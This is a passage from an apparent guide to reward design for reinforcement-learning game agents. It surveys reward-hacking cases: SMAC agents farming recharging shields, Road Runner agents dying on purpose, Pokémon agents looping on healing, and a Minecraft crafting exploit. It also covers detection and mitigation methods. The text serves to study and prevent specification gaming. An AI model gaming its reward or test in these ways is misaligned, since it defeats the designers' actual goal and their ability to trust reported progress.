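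(CoastRunners is a browser game, although many accounts, including that of Dharna and colleagues, call it an Atari title. OpenAI trained on it with Universe, software that lets an agent use a program through the screen and controls. As Clark, in *Building Better AI with Kongregate Games*, explains, the first release of Universe included many web games.)

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of small StarCraft II battles in which a separate agent controls each soldier. According to *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), the goal is to win as many battles as possible, but by default agents are rewarded for damaging and killing enemies as well as for winning. Some enemies have shields that slowly recharge. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of SMAC's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that agents stopped killing these enemies and instead repeatedly let the shields recharge and damaged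 them again.

*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows this happening within a single training run. Three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, faced five Zealots, which are stronger up close. The sensible tactic is to shoot, retreat and shoot again, and the agents soon won almost every battle. Later, their average return rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable. Shooting and retreating can also keep a Zealot alive while its shield recharges, so the skill that won battles worked just as well for farming points. The same learning method mastered the other 13 battles in the set. Someone who saw only the win rates might have blamed the method for the one failure.

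*SMAClite* (2023), which describes a lightweight version of SMAC, explains that SMAC scales its reward so that destroying every enemy once should return at most 20. Agents can exceed 20 only by damaging health or shields that have grown back. A small excess is normal in a long fight, but a return of 30 would be hard to explain that way. When designers can calculate the most that a straightforward win could earn, a higher return is a reason to watch the agent play, as it would have been in CoastRunners.

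Dharna and colleagues write that SMAC's designers patched the exploit, but don't say how. The patch can't have been complete, since the same behaviour appeared in the 2021 experiment and *SMAClite* still warns of returns above 20. SMAC also offers a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which agents can't farm, but *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* calls learning from it prohibitively hard in most battles. A designer could also reward damage only when an enemy's combined health and shields reach a new low, so that agents earn nothing for removing the same shield points again after they recharge.

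### Progress that the agent can undo and repeat

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and gets points for eating birdseed and for knocking the coyote out. Level 1 has a limited number of points, but an agent that dies at the right moment can replay part of the level and collect points there again. Agents trained on the score learn to die on purpose, because they earn more by repeating Level 1 than by going on to Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

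Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) call this a local optimum in *Trial without Error*. Better policies exist, but the agent would have to accept a lower score for a while to find one. So dying on Level 1, unlike circling in the lagoon, is worthwhile only because the agent is still bad at Level 2. More practice on Level 2 would help, but an agent that keeps dying on Level 1 gets little of it.

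Saunders and colleagues tried to stop the deaths by having a person watch the agent for four and a half hours and block every move that would have lost it a life on Level 1. A neural network trained to imitate these decisions then took over. The agent rarely died for a long time, but after 16 million frames it was dying nearly as often as one with no oversight. Videos showed it running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The blocking network had presumably been trained on too few examples like this to recognise the danger.

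The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the network's 20,000 training frames, then retrained it. Deaths fell from one in 500 frames to one in 10,000, compared with one in 200 without oversight. The researchers also tried letting the agent die and giving it a penalty for dying that was larger than any score it could earn, but the deaths never stopped completely.

Deaths had also spiked a few times before the agent found its new trick. Saunders and colleagues could tell that those spikes were ordinary failures because reward fell as deaths rose. If an agent dies more often and its reward doesn't fall, it may be gaining something from dying.

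An agent can undo progress without dying. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to steer a bicycle earned reward for moving closer to a goal. It circled the goal at varying distances, collecting reward on each approach, and never reached it. The healing reward in Pokémon Red has the same fault, because it rewards recovered health without penalising lost health.

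A designer can check for this fault on paper by tracing a loop that returns the agent to the same situation and adding up the rewards along the way. If the total is positive, the agent can gain points by repeating the loop. The usual fix is to subtract as much reward for moving backward as the agent gets for moving forward, which is roughly what potential-based shaping does.

### Means rewarded as ends

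Agents also farm rewards that are learned rather than written by hand. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them the score. An annotator, which in most runs was a program standing in for a person, chose the better of two clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and its output for each screen became the agent's reward.

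Normally the annotator kept comparing new clips while the agent trained. In a separate test, Ibarz and colleagues froze a reward network from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse, and their game scores collapsed while the network's reward kept rising.

Marklund and colleagues describe two of these failures. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, the player has to jump up to a window and catch a suspect, but the agent paced left and right below it. Sometimes it jumped and missed, which suggests that the learned reward also favoured almost catching the suspect.

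Ibarz and colleagues could detect the problem because they had the real score to check the learned reward against. They found lasting failures only when the learned reward was frozen. When the annotator kept comparing examples of the agent's behaviour during training, they could mark down a useless behaviour as soon as it became common.

Marklund and colleagues explain the ladder case as a confusion of reward with value, and treat the reward for almost catching the suspect as a separate problem. The reward of a situation is what the agent gets for being in it, while its value also includes what the agent can expect to get afterwards. The top of the ladder has high value because the key comes next, but reaching it earns no points in itself. Suppose the reward that the agent trains on contains some of each:

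faulty reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

Here β is the share of value in the mixture. Marklund and colleagues show how much damage a small β can do in a game with three states: an ordinary state, a stepping stone and a goal. With illustrative numbers, the agent waits 100 steps on average in the ordinary state before it reaches the stepping stone, which gives a reward of −1. On the next step it can move to the goal, which gives 20, and then it returns to the ordinary state. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step.

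Suppose the faulty reward gives 1 for the stepping stone instead of −1. A round trip then earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, but an agent that stays on the stepping stone earns 1 per step. The best policy under the faulty reward is therefore to stay there for ever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. Any reward for the stepping stone above about 0.2, or 1% of the reward for the goal, causes this.

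Marklund and colleagues prove that even a small β has this effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait long enough. They say a game is vulnerable when the agent can't return often to situations with high reward, but can return often to situations with high value and below-average reward. They stress that the proof covers only their three-state example.

An agent that receives the value of its current state as a reward at every step can collect reward by standing still. Using value as a shaping potential avoids this, because the agent then gains only when value increases.

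A reward learned from people's comparisons of gameplay clips can reflect the points they expect the player to score later. Someone comparing two clips in which the player scores no points may prefer the one that ends with the player nearer the key. The standard learning method assumes that people judge only what happens during a clip, so it treats being near the key as rewarding in itself.

This account doesn't fully fit the experiment with the frozen networks. A program made most of the comparisons using the game's score, so those comparisons involved no anticipation. The frozen networks were probably trained on them, since Ibarz and colleagues took each network from the best of several runs and seem to have had only one run per game with human annotators. Some of the runs also included automatic comparisons that always preferred an expert's play to the agent's early attempts. An expert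 climbs the ladder, so these comparisons could have led the networks to reward climbing it without anyone thinking about the key.

The runs with human annotators support the explanation better. The annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless movements instead of exploring.

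The analysis applies quite directly to XP. A designer who rewards XP because stronger characters win more often is deliberately rewarding a means to winning. The toy dungeon also has the two features that make this dangerous: the agent can go through the door only once, and it can kill a slime every five steps.

### Signals set off by noise

In an account that Dharna and colleagues published, Whidden describes an early reward for seeing new screens, which he used to encourage his Pokémon Red agent to explore. The program compared each screen with a collection of shrunken screenshots. If none was similar enough, the program rewarded the agent and added the screen to the collection.

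At first this worked well, and the agent quickly left its starting room and went outdoors. Then it stopped exploring and stayed in one part of the first town. Whidden found that the animated water, animated flowers and people walking about there together kept producing screens that counted as new. Whidden concluded that the agent could earn this reward more easily by staying there than by travelling.

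A few moving elements can produce many different screens because their combinations multiply. Suppose the water and the flowers each have 4 pictures and two people can each stand in 10 places. The same spot can then produce 1,600 different screens. Whidden fixed this by requiring a bigger difference before a screen counted as new. The animations then earned no repeated rewards, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. However, if the threshold is too high, a new room that looks much like an old one could also go unrewarded.

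Rewarding new map coordinates, as *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* does, avoids this problem because flowers don't change the agent's position. Dharna and colleagues warn that replacing pixels with a more abstract description may not solve the problem, because the agent may find something else that keeps changing. In NetHack, for example, an agent trained with a method called Motif earned reward by making its character hallucinate.

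### Gaps in the simulator

The reward in the other SMAC case was hard to fault, because these early experiments had no shaping rewards and agents could earn reward only by winning. Jakob Foerster, who worked on SMAC, told Dharna and colleagues that reward was going up and the team thought training was going to plan. When they looked at the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the software let them control their soldiers. StarCraft II's built-in AI then took over and fought for them fairly competently.

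Samvelyan, Foerster and their colleagues fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer stepped in.

A designer can tell a gap in the simulator from a faulty reward by imagining a person earning the same reward by playing as intended. A person who wins battles has done what the SMAC designers wanted, so the reward for winning is sound, and the problem is that the agents didn't do the fighting. The reward for damage is faulty because a person could earn a huge return by damaging the same shields over and over without winning. Changing the reward for winning would have been an indirect way to close the gap at the boundary, and increasing it would only have made leaving the area more attractive.

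Dharna and colleagues decide whether a reward is faulty partly by how the designers repaired the problem. They say they would have classed the boundary case as a faulty reward if the SMAC team had penalised agents for leaving the area. This test is hard to use for someone who has found an exploit but hasn't yet chosen a repair. The classification can also be unclear after a repair. Dharna and colleagues describe hide-and-seek agents that ran away for ever across an endless playground until the researchers both built walls and penalised agents for going too far.

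### Questions to ask about an XP source

These cases suggest that, before training, a designer can ask of each source of XP whether the agent can repeat it, how fast and at what risk, and whether finishing the game stops the agent from earning more XP from it.

The first question has to cover indirect ways of collecting XP from the same source again, such as dying, leaving an area and coming back, or losing something in order to regain it. If the agent can't collect the XP again by any route, the source can delay the agent but can't keep it occupied forever.

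Speed means XP per step, including steps spent walking, waiting and recovering. The designer should compare it with the rate the agent can earn by advancing at its current skill, which may be far lower than a good player's. For example, Road Runner agents replayed Level 1 because they were poor at Level 2.

Risk limits farming only if failure costs the agent something. Suppose each fight with a slime in the toy dungeon kills the agent with probability p, ending the episode before it receives the XP. Farming for ever is then worth

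2wq/(1 − q), where q = (1 − p)γ⁵

With γ = 0.99 and a weight of 1, staying to fight is worth 38.8 if there is no risk, 11.9 if each fight has a 10% chance of killing the agent, and 6.4 if that chance is 20%. Leaving at once is worth 8.18, so the agent should leave if a fight is more than about 15.5% likely to kill it. At a weight of 0.25, a 1% risk is enough to make leaving the better choice. Weak monsters are therefore the ones to check first, because the agent can keep fighting them for points at little risk. NetHack programs that farm on the first dungeon level collect points this way.

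A designer can also add a penalty, but it has to apply while the agent is farming points. The version of SMAC in *UneVEn* (2020) penalises agents for damage to their own soldiers. That makes some farming less rewarding, but it would have little effect on Stalkers that stay out of the Zealots' reach.

The last question matters because an agent that finishes may give up a steady reward. In the toy dungeon with γ = 0.99 and no risk, farming beats leaving once the weight exceeds 0.21. If the episode continued after the door and there were slimes on the other side too, the agent would lose only the kills it could have made during the 20-step walk, and the break-even weight would rise to about 1.16.

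Here are the answers for the sources in the cases above:

| Source of reward | Why the agent can repeat it | Cost of repeating it | Does progress end the income? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets in CoastRunners | They reappear | Fires and crashes | Yes, when the race ends |
| Enemy shields in SMAC | They recharge | Waiting, and some risk of not winning | Yes, when the last enemy dies |
| Level 1 of Road Runner | Dying restarts part of it | A life | Yes, though Level 2 offers new points |
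| Top of the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge | The reward comes at every step | None | Yes, when the level ends |
| Animated screens in Pokémon Red | The animations combine in new ways | None | No, other places have new screens too |

An agent may stay where it is even when moving on would lose it no reward in the long run. In the example with the flowers, the next town had plenty of new screens, but the agent could get them more easily by the water.

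These questions won't reveal a loophole in the simulator. A reward of 1 for winning a battle passes all of them, because the agent can collect it only once and only by winning. The SMAC agents still found a way to avoid the fighting.

### When finding the exploit is the purpose

An unexpected strategy can be good play. In another SMAC battle from *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, six Zealots face 24 Zerglings, which are weaker but far too numerous to fight in the open. SMAC's designers expected agents to defend a narrow passage. Instead, one or two Zealots drew most of the enemies away and died while the others hid in a corner. The survivors later attacked the Zerglings from behind and killed them one by one. Nothing needed fixing, because the agents won the battle themselves and within the rules.

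Game developers may also want an agent to break the rules. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) used agents at the game company Electronic Arts to look for bugs. In one test map, they left a wall without the invisible shape that stops characters from passing through it. A scripted test character kept to its planned paths and missed the flaw. The learning agent, which was rewarded for getting closer to a series of goals, soon started walking through the wall because it was a shortcut.

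Another map had five places where a player could get stuck. The researchers marked where each agent was when its time ran out, and the marks revealed all five. Their system made about 30,000 moves a second, which they compare to 3,000 people playing at once. They argue that an agent's ignorance of how people are supposed to play, usually a disadvantage, helps it find such places.

Bergdahl and colleagues planted these faults in the maps, so the results don't show how many unknown bugs an agent would find in a finished game. The agent also used the hole only because it led toward a goal, and with a different reward it might have walked past. To find the weak points in an XP table, a designer could therefore train an agent that takes little compute on XP alone and see which behaviour it settles on.

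## Testing a trained agent against the intended goal

Reviewing an XP table before training catches only the exploits the designer thinks of, so the designer should also test the trained agent. The test should use a measure of success that isn't part of the reward. If the reward is XP, that measure could be the number of bosses beaten or areas reached. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, likewise recommends logging the real measures of a task separately from the training reward.

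The designer should compare the two numbers throughout training. Skalse and colleagues describe a pattern in which the proxy and the true reward first rise together, and then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. A single early test would miss the collapse, and if the only test comes at the end, the better agent from the middle of the run may already be gone. To guard against this, the designer can save a copy of the agent at regular intervals, let each copy play some episodes, and plot both numbers against training time.

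Part of the comparison can be made before any training. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes two short hand-written programs that control a simulated cleaner. One always takes dirt to the bin, and the other just conceals any dirt the cleaner is standing on. Over 20 random layouts, the first program averaged 23.9 on the proxy reward and 3.6 on the true reward, while the second averaged 24.0 and 0.0. The proxy therefore gave an agent no reason to prefer taking dirt to the bin, although this test required someone to think of concealing dirt first.

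### Four rewards in Pokémon Red

In Pokémon Red, the player catches creatures, carries up to six in a party and sends them into battle, where they gain XP and levels. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents on roughly the first fifth of the game, up to the end of Cerulean City. In most experiments the agent started with Squirtle, a water creature with an advantage over the first boss, Brock.

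The reward has four parts. Three are the rewards already described for completed events (2 each), new map coordinates (0.005 each) and recovered health (2.5 for one creature's full recovery). The fourth depends on L, the sum of the levels of every creature in the party:

level reward = 0.5 × min[ L, 22 + (L − 22)/4 ]

Up to a total of 22, each level adds 0.5, so four levels are worth as much as one event. Above 22, each level adds 0.125, and it takes 16 to match an event. (The formula gives a running total. Presumably the agent receives only the increase, since paying the total at every step would swamp the other rewards.)

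The bend is meant to discourage the agent from fighting wild creatures over and over. Pleines and colleagues describe 22 as a reasonable level for facing Misty, the second boss. That threshold makes sense for one creature, but the formula adds up the levels of the whole party, so four creatures at level 6 are already past the bend.

Because the reward is based on the party's combined levels, the agent can also raise it quickly by catching creatures. A newly caught level-8 creature adds 8 to the total at once, which earns a reward of 4 below the point where each level starts to count for less, and 1 above it. Pleines and colleagues wanted the reward to encourage catching, but a bigger party is not necessarily a stronger one.

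They used seven milestones as their outside measure: reaching Viridian Forest, beating Brock, reaching Mt. Moon, reaching Cerulean City, beating Misty, completing a quest for a character called Bill, and beating a thief. The measure overlaps slightly with the reward, because beating a boss is also an event worth 2. They trained each version of the agent five times from different random starting points and tested each run 25 times during training, with 30 episodes per test. They also recorded 30 playthroughs by skilled human players.

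### What changed without each reward

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what that part did. These are the main results for agents that started with Squirtle. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation, which measures how much results varied.

| Reward | Milestones (of 7) | Reached Cerulean City | Events completed | Highest level | Party size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
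| All four parts | 4.19 ± 0.2 | 85% | 51.8 | 27.5 | 3.5 |
| No level reward | 4.60 ± 0.7 | 79% | 57.7 | 27.5 | 1.6 |
| No healing reward | 3.94 ± 0.2 | 91% | 43.2 | 23.4 | 3.7 |
| Navigation reward × 10 | 1.04 ± 0.1 | 0% | 16.4 | 9.1 | 1.0 |
| No navigation reward | 0.00 | 0% | 13.4 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Skilled human players | 7.00 | 100% | 50.5 | 26.2 | 2.1 |

Agents with the full reward completed slightly more events than the human players, but only 4.2 of the 7 milestones. Many events are optional, such as getting a potion from a bystander, and each event adds 2 to the reward. Defeating Misty adds no more than getting the potion, and the agents often skipped her. Judging the agents by events, which the reward includes, would have put them level with skilled humans.

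Removing the level reward left the highest level unchanged at 27.5. Pleines and colleagues suggest that agents without it concentrated on events, most of which are battles with other trainers that give plenty of XP, so they gained levels as a by-product of advancing. The level reward did change the size of the party, as one would expect from a formula that rewards catching so heavily.

The level reward brought no visible benefit, but the results don't establish that it did harm. Milestones rose from 4.19 to 4.60 without it, but the spread across five runs gives this difference of 0.41 a standard error of about 0.33, so it could easily be chance. If the spread stayed the same, it would take about 13 runs of each version for a difference of this size to reach two standard errors. The table also shows each version at the point in training where it did best on milestones, which tends to favor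 versions whose results fluctuate more.

The navigation reward had by far the largest effect. Without it, agents visited 35 coordinates on average and completed no milestones. When it was set to ten times its normal value, they did almost nothing but explore, avoided battles and menus to save steps, and rarely beat Brock.

Agents trained with the tenfold exploration reward also explored less, visiting 3,284 coordinates compared with 4,275 at the normal weight. An episode starts with a budget of 10,240 steps and gains 2,048 for each completed event, so agents that ignored events ran out of time. Under the tenfold reward, visiting 4,275 coordinates would have earned 214, but these agents earned 164, so they weren't maximising even their own reward over a whole episode. This is probably because the discount factor of 0.997 gives a horizon of about 333 steps, which makes extra time thousands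 of steps later nearly worthless.

The same short horizon also distorted the choice of starting creature. Agents that could pick their own consistently took Charmander, which takes one fewer button press to reach, although Squirtle is the best choice against Brock. Getting the event reward of 2 one step sooner is worth about 0.006. Beating Brock also earns 2, but it comes more than 3,000 steps later, when discounting has reduced it to about 0.0002. No reasonable change to the four weights would fix this, and a designer who looked only at the reward table would miss it.

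### How the healing reward failed

The healing reward was most harmful to agents that started with Bulbasaur. Bulbasaur and the Zubats in Mt. Moon can drain each other's health to restore their own. The agents learned to fight Zubats in nearly endless battles, in which both sides kept losing and recovering health. When Bulbasaur was about to faint, the agents went to a healing centre and collected the reward there too.

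These agents healed 399 times per episode, compared with 13 for Squirtle agents and 23 for human players. They beat Brock in 95% of episodes but never reached Cerulean City. If an average heal restored a tenth of a creature's health, 399 heals would earn a reward of about 100, as much as 50 events.

Removing the healing reward had very different effects depending on the starting creature. This is the share of episodes in which agents reached Cerulean City:

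| Starting creature | With healing reward | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Squirtle | 85% | 91% |
| Charmander | 53% | 88% |
| Bulbasaur | 0% | 26% |
| Agent's own choice | 75% | 45% |

The reward seems to have helped Squirtle agents later in the game, since 27% beat Misty with it and 7% without it. It drew agents to healing centres, and a party that faints restarts at the last centre it visited. Agents that never used one had to walk back from the first town. In the last row, agents with a free choice took Charmander and yet did worse without the reward. This apparent contradiction may be due to chance, because those runs began earlier in the game and varied a great deal.

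Some averages also hide runs that went wrong. With Charmander, a free choice, or a type of network that has memory, at least one run in five settled on fighting near the first town and going home to the player's mother to heal. The agents with memory beat Brock in 76% of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Four runs at 95% and one at zero would produce almost the same figures. A designer should therefore look at each run separately, because the average may not match how any of the agents performed.

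### What an ablation can miss

An ablation shows what a reward adds when all the others remain in place. If two rewards encourage the same behaviour, removing either one may change nothing, and a designer could wrongly conclude that neither is needed.

The level reward is a likely case, because a creature's health rises when it gains a level and the healing reward counts that increase. If a level takes a creature from 50 health to 52, the healing reward gives about 0.10, nearly as much as the 0.125 that the level reward gives above the bend. The agents without a level reward were therefore still rewarded for gaining levels. Removing the healing reward lowered the highest level by about four, but that may be because the agents rested less and fought less.

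Testing combinations of rewards would settle such questions. Four rewards can be present or absent in 16 combinations, and Pleines and colleagues published four of these for Squirtle, all of which include the events reward. A training run took about 36 hours, so five runs of every combination would take 120 days on one machine, and the test episodes would take about as long again. A designer with less time could test only the pairs that seem likely to overlap, such as levels and healing.

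An ablation also doesn't show how an agent earns its reward. A low milestone count shows that the Bulbasaur agents failed, but finding out why requires counting heals and looking at the battles.

### Abler agents can do worse

An agent that passes its test may fail after more training or with a larger network. In the experiments on nine faulty rewards, Pan and colleagues varied the size of the agent's network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some cases they also varied training time, how finely the agent could control its actions, or how accurate its observations were. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward.

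In four of the nine cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. One of these was a simulation of cars joining a motorway, in which the goal was short journeys and the proxy was average speed. Agents with small networks let their car merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their car on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway kept their speed, so the average rose even though the stopped car made no progress. The agents with small networks had merged only because they hadn't learned this higher-scoring behaviour.

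Greater ability didn't always lower the true reward. In the Atari game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more. But some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level, and collected the survival reward there.

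Pan and colleagues also checked whether the proxy and the true reward rose and fell together across 30 episodes of play. They usually did, but agents still found ways to raise the proxy at the expense of the true reward. The correlation was stronger for agents early in training than for fully trained ones. If XP and milestones rise together in the first hours of training, that is therefore only weak evidence that they will still do so in the last hours.

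Researchers now use these environments as a benchmark. For example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) used them to test a way of correcting faulty rewards.

### Attempts at automatic detection

Measuring the true reward often is sometimes impractical. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad agents without measuring it by comparing each agent with a trusted one that people had checked and found acceptable. Their detectors measured how far the two agents' action probabilities differed at each moment of play. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen bad agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%.

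No detector worked well on every task. One based on the average difference scored 89% on a traffic task but 45% on the epidemic task. Another, based on how widely the difference varied during an episode, scored 88% on the epidemic task but only 57% on a different traffic task. The tests were also small. The epidemic task had 6 bad agents and 7 acceptable ones, which makes 42 pairs. The first detector ranked 19 of them correctly and the second ranked 37.

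Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, report better results from six detectors combined. In 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, the detectors found 81.7% of the cases of reward hacking, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. At the reported rate of hacking, this means roughly 100 false alarms and 80 missed cases. However, the detectors for the two most common kinds of hacking compare the proxy with the true objective, so they require a measure of the true objective, which a designer might hope to do without.

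The study's episode counts are also hard to reconcile. It collected 15,247 episodes from 15 environments, 5 algorithms and 10 runs of each pairing, which is about 20 episodes per run. Yet it reports that hacking typically appears between episodes 200 and 800. The researchers may have kept only a sample of episodes, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

In a second experiment, Shihab and colleagues varied how dense a reward was, how well it matched the goal and how complex it was, and tested every combination. This design can reveal interactions that a simple ablation misses. They found less hacking with dense rewards, especially when the reward also matched the goal well. This is surprising because agents have farmed dense rewards in many other cases. The result is a weak reason to choose a dense reward, since it comes from five purpose-built environments in a paper with unexplained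 figures.

In most games a designer has less need for a detector, because the software can easily record which bosses the agent has beaten and which areas it has reached.

### Signs to watch during training

Episode length is one of the easiest warning signs to check. *Reward Shaping* (2026), a developer's account of training an agent for the card-battle game Slay the Spire 2, describes a reward that penalised losing health and gave points for killing enemies. Enemies attack when the player ends a turn, so the agent delayed ending its turn by playing every card it had, including useless ones. Fights that take a reasonable player 5 or 6 turns lasted more than 40, and the agent often eventually lost to accumulated damage and weakening effects.

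The developer noticed the stalling from the graph of episode length. The win rate, an outside measure, did not reveal it, because it had climbed to 40–50%, which looked like ordinary progress. With a later reward, the agent won 70–85% of its fights. An outside measure can therefore rise while an exploit holds it back, and without a known target, this can't be seen from the measure alone.

Whether an episode's length is suspicious depends on the game. In the Pokémon Red study, completed events extend the episode, so the longest episodes come from agents that are making progress. Human playthroughs give a normal range for episode length and for everything else the designer counts.

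Repeated states are another sign. *PokeRL* records how often the agent visits each tile and looks for repeated patterns in its last 20 actions. It counts an episode as a loop if the agent visited one tile more than 10 times or the pattern detector fired more than 20 times. The share of episodes that were loops fell from 41.2% to 4.7% after the developers added penalties for looping.

That result needs some caution because the penalties target the same tile visits and action patterns that define a loop, so the agents were trained on the measure used to evaluate them. Counts of those visits and patterns are more informative when they aren't part of the reward. *PokeRL* doesn't report how often agents completed their tasks without the penalties, so the figures show that the agents looped less but not that they got further. It also says that Pleines and colleagues used more than 25 reward components,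 when they used four.

*PokeRL* also counts how often the agent presses each button. Before the changes, 32% of actions were presses of the A button and 28% did nothing. An agent that spends most of its time this way probably isn't playing the game, even if its reward is high.

A designer should also record how much reward comes from each source. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that people often misjudge what small rewards add up to. A separate total for each source reveals the error. In Pokémon Red, agents with the full reward earned about 21 from new coordinates and at most 104 from events. With the tenfold navigation reward, agents earned 164 from coordinates and at most 33 from events. These totals show the shift from events to coordinates even without a count of milestones.

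Reward totals don't explain an agent's behaviour, so someone has to watch replays. A total wouldn't show, for example, that an agent had stopped to look at animated flowers. A reviewer can start with a few random episodes from each saved copy of the agent. Episodes with unusually high reward or unusual length are also worth watching.

Lost games are also worth watching. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) describes Pokémon battle agents that received small rewards for health, status effects and knockouts, plus a reward term for the battle's result with a weight of 100. The agents still tended to prolong clearly lost battles with healing moves. This is probably because no move could change the result by then, so the moves differed only in the small rewards they earned. The win rate wouldn't show this behavior, because the agent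 loses those battles either way.

### Why a designer can't prove the reward safe instead

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues rules out, for nearly any XP reward, showing in advance that raising the proxy can never lower the true reward, so the trained agent has to be tested.

In the toy dungeon, with γ = 0.99 and a weight of 0.1 per XP, the proxy return is 8.18 for leaving at once, 3.88 for farming forever and 0 for standing still. The designer cares only about the door, so farming has a true return of 0. An agent that leaves at once 24% of the time and otherwise stands still has a proxy return and a true return of 1.96 each. If it switches to farming forever, its proxy return rises to 3.88 and its true return falls to 0. The reward is therefore hackable, even though leaving at once maximizes it.

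The general proof uses mixtures in the same way. For any policy, some mixture of the best and worst policies matches it on the proxy, and some mixture matches it on the true reward. Unless the two mixtures are identical, one halfway between them is better than the policy on one measure and worse on the other. Only rewards that rank every policy in the same order escape this, apart from a reward that treats all policies alike. (Policies that don't remember an initial coin toss need a harder proof, with the same result.)

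The theorem still holds among policies with nearly the best proxy return, which are the ones training should keep. In the dungeon, killing one slime and then leaving returns 7.97 on the proxy and 7.78 on the true reward. Leaving at once 96% of the time and otherwise standing still returns 7.85 on both, so it is worse on the proxy but better on the true reward.

However, a non-trivial safe proxy always exists if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. Training a neural network doesn't confine the network to a list that the designer has checked.

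A hackable reward may still produce a good agent, so the designer has to test the agent itself. Skalse and colleagues consider rewards learned from human feedback almost certainly hackable, and they recommend training a policy on such rewards in a safe, controlled setting and validating it before deployment.

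## Replacing or restraining a reward that is being gamed

Once tests show that an agent is farming XP, the designer can limit how much XP reward it collects, penalise particular behaviour, keep the agent close to play that people consider acceptable, or replace the reward with a learned one. Potential-based shaping also removes the incentive to farm, provided the rest of the reward is sound. Limits are the easiest to try, because most take only a few lines of code.

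### Limiting what the agent can collect

The simplest limit is a cap on the total XP reward the environment gives in an episode. In the toy dungeon with a weight of 1, γ = 0.99 and a cap of 20, the agent reaches the cap after ten slimes. Its best policy is then to leave, for a return of 20.3, because staying forever returns only 15.3. With the cap, the agent loses 50 steps to farming instead of farming forever.

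A cap works even if the designer doesn't know which monster the agent is farming. But the agent will still reach the cap by the easiest route, and after that XP gives it no guidance. In a long game, the designer could raise the cap each time the agent beats a boss. The bend in the Pokémon Red level reward is a softer limit, since it cuts the reward for further levels to a quarter rather than to zero.

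Rewarding each source only once takes a little more work, because the environment has to record what the agent has collected and the designer has to decide when two sources count as the same. If the game replaces each dead slime with a new one, rewarding each slime once changes nothing, so the designer has to give the reward once per kind of monster or once per place. The agent also needs to see or remember what it has collected, or the same kill will seem to be rewarded at random.

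A designer can also shrink the reward with each repetition. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) rewarded a NetHack agent for certain messages on the screen and divided each reward by N³, where N counts how often that message has appeared in the episode. The second appearance brings an eighth of the first reward, and endless repetition adds only about 20% to the first reward. Under this rule, the agent in the toy dungeon should kill one slime and leave, whereas dividing by N would make it worth killing four.

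When Klissarov and colleagues removed the division, their agent got stuck in endless loops. The reward encouraged it to interact with armour and weapons, but the software gave it no action for using them. Even with the division, some repeated actions can be missed because messages are matched by exact wording. Picking up 4 gold pieces and picking up 5 produce different messages, so each can earn the full reward the first time.

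Capping a reward or giving it only once doesn't help if the agent can trigger it without the achievement, because even the first reward can be false. Dharna and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent for the building game Minecraft that was rewarded for obtaining items. If it clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory quickly enough, the item appeared in the inventory even though the agent hadn't made it. The agent couldn't use these items, but the reward function counted them, so it was rewarded for a crafting table without having one to make a pickaxe on. The designer has to check for something the agent can't fake, such as whether it used up the wood.

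### Fading out the XP reward

The designer can also gradually reduce the XP weight to zero during training, so that XP helps the agent early on but only the goal reward remains by the end. This removes the incentive for every XP exploit, including those nobody has noticed. It can't fix a fault in the goal reward, such as the StarCraft reward that ranked a stalled tie above a loss.

It is difficult to time the fading of the weight. If the weight in the toy dungeon falls steadily from 1 to 0, farming remains the best policy until the weight drops below 0.21, which is 79% of the way through training. By then the agent may farm so consistently that it never tries the door. As the weight approaches zero, the agent would earn almost nothing, like an untrained agent rewarded only for winning. It is safer to start fading once the agent reaches the goal in some episodes, and to pause if it stops doing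 so.

Reward rescaling can also undo the fading of the XP reward, because it scales the shrinking reward back up while the agent collects no other reward. The designer should therefore check the rewards that reach the learning algorithm.

### Ending the episode when progress stops

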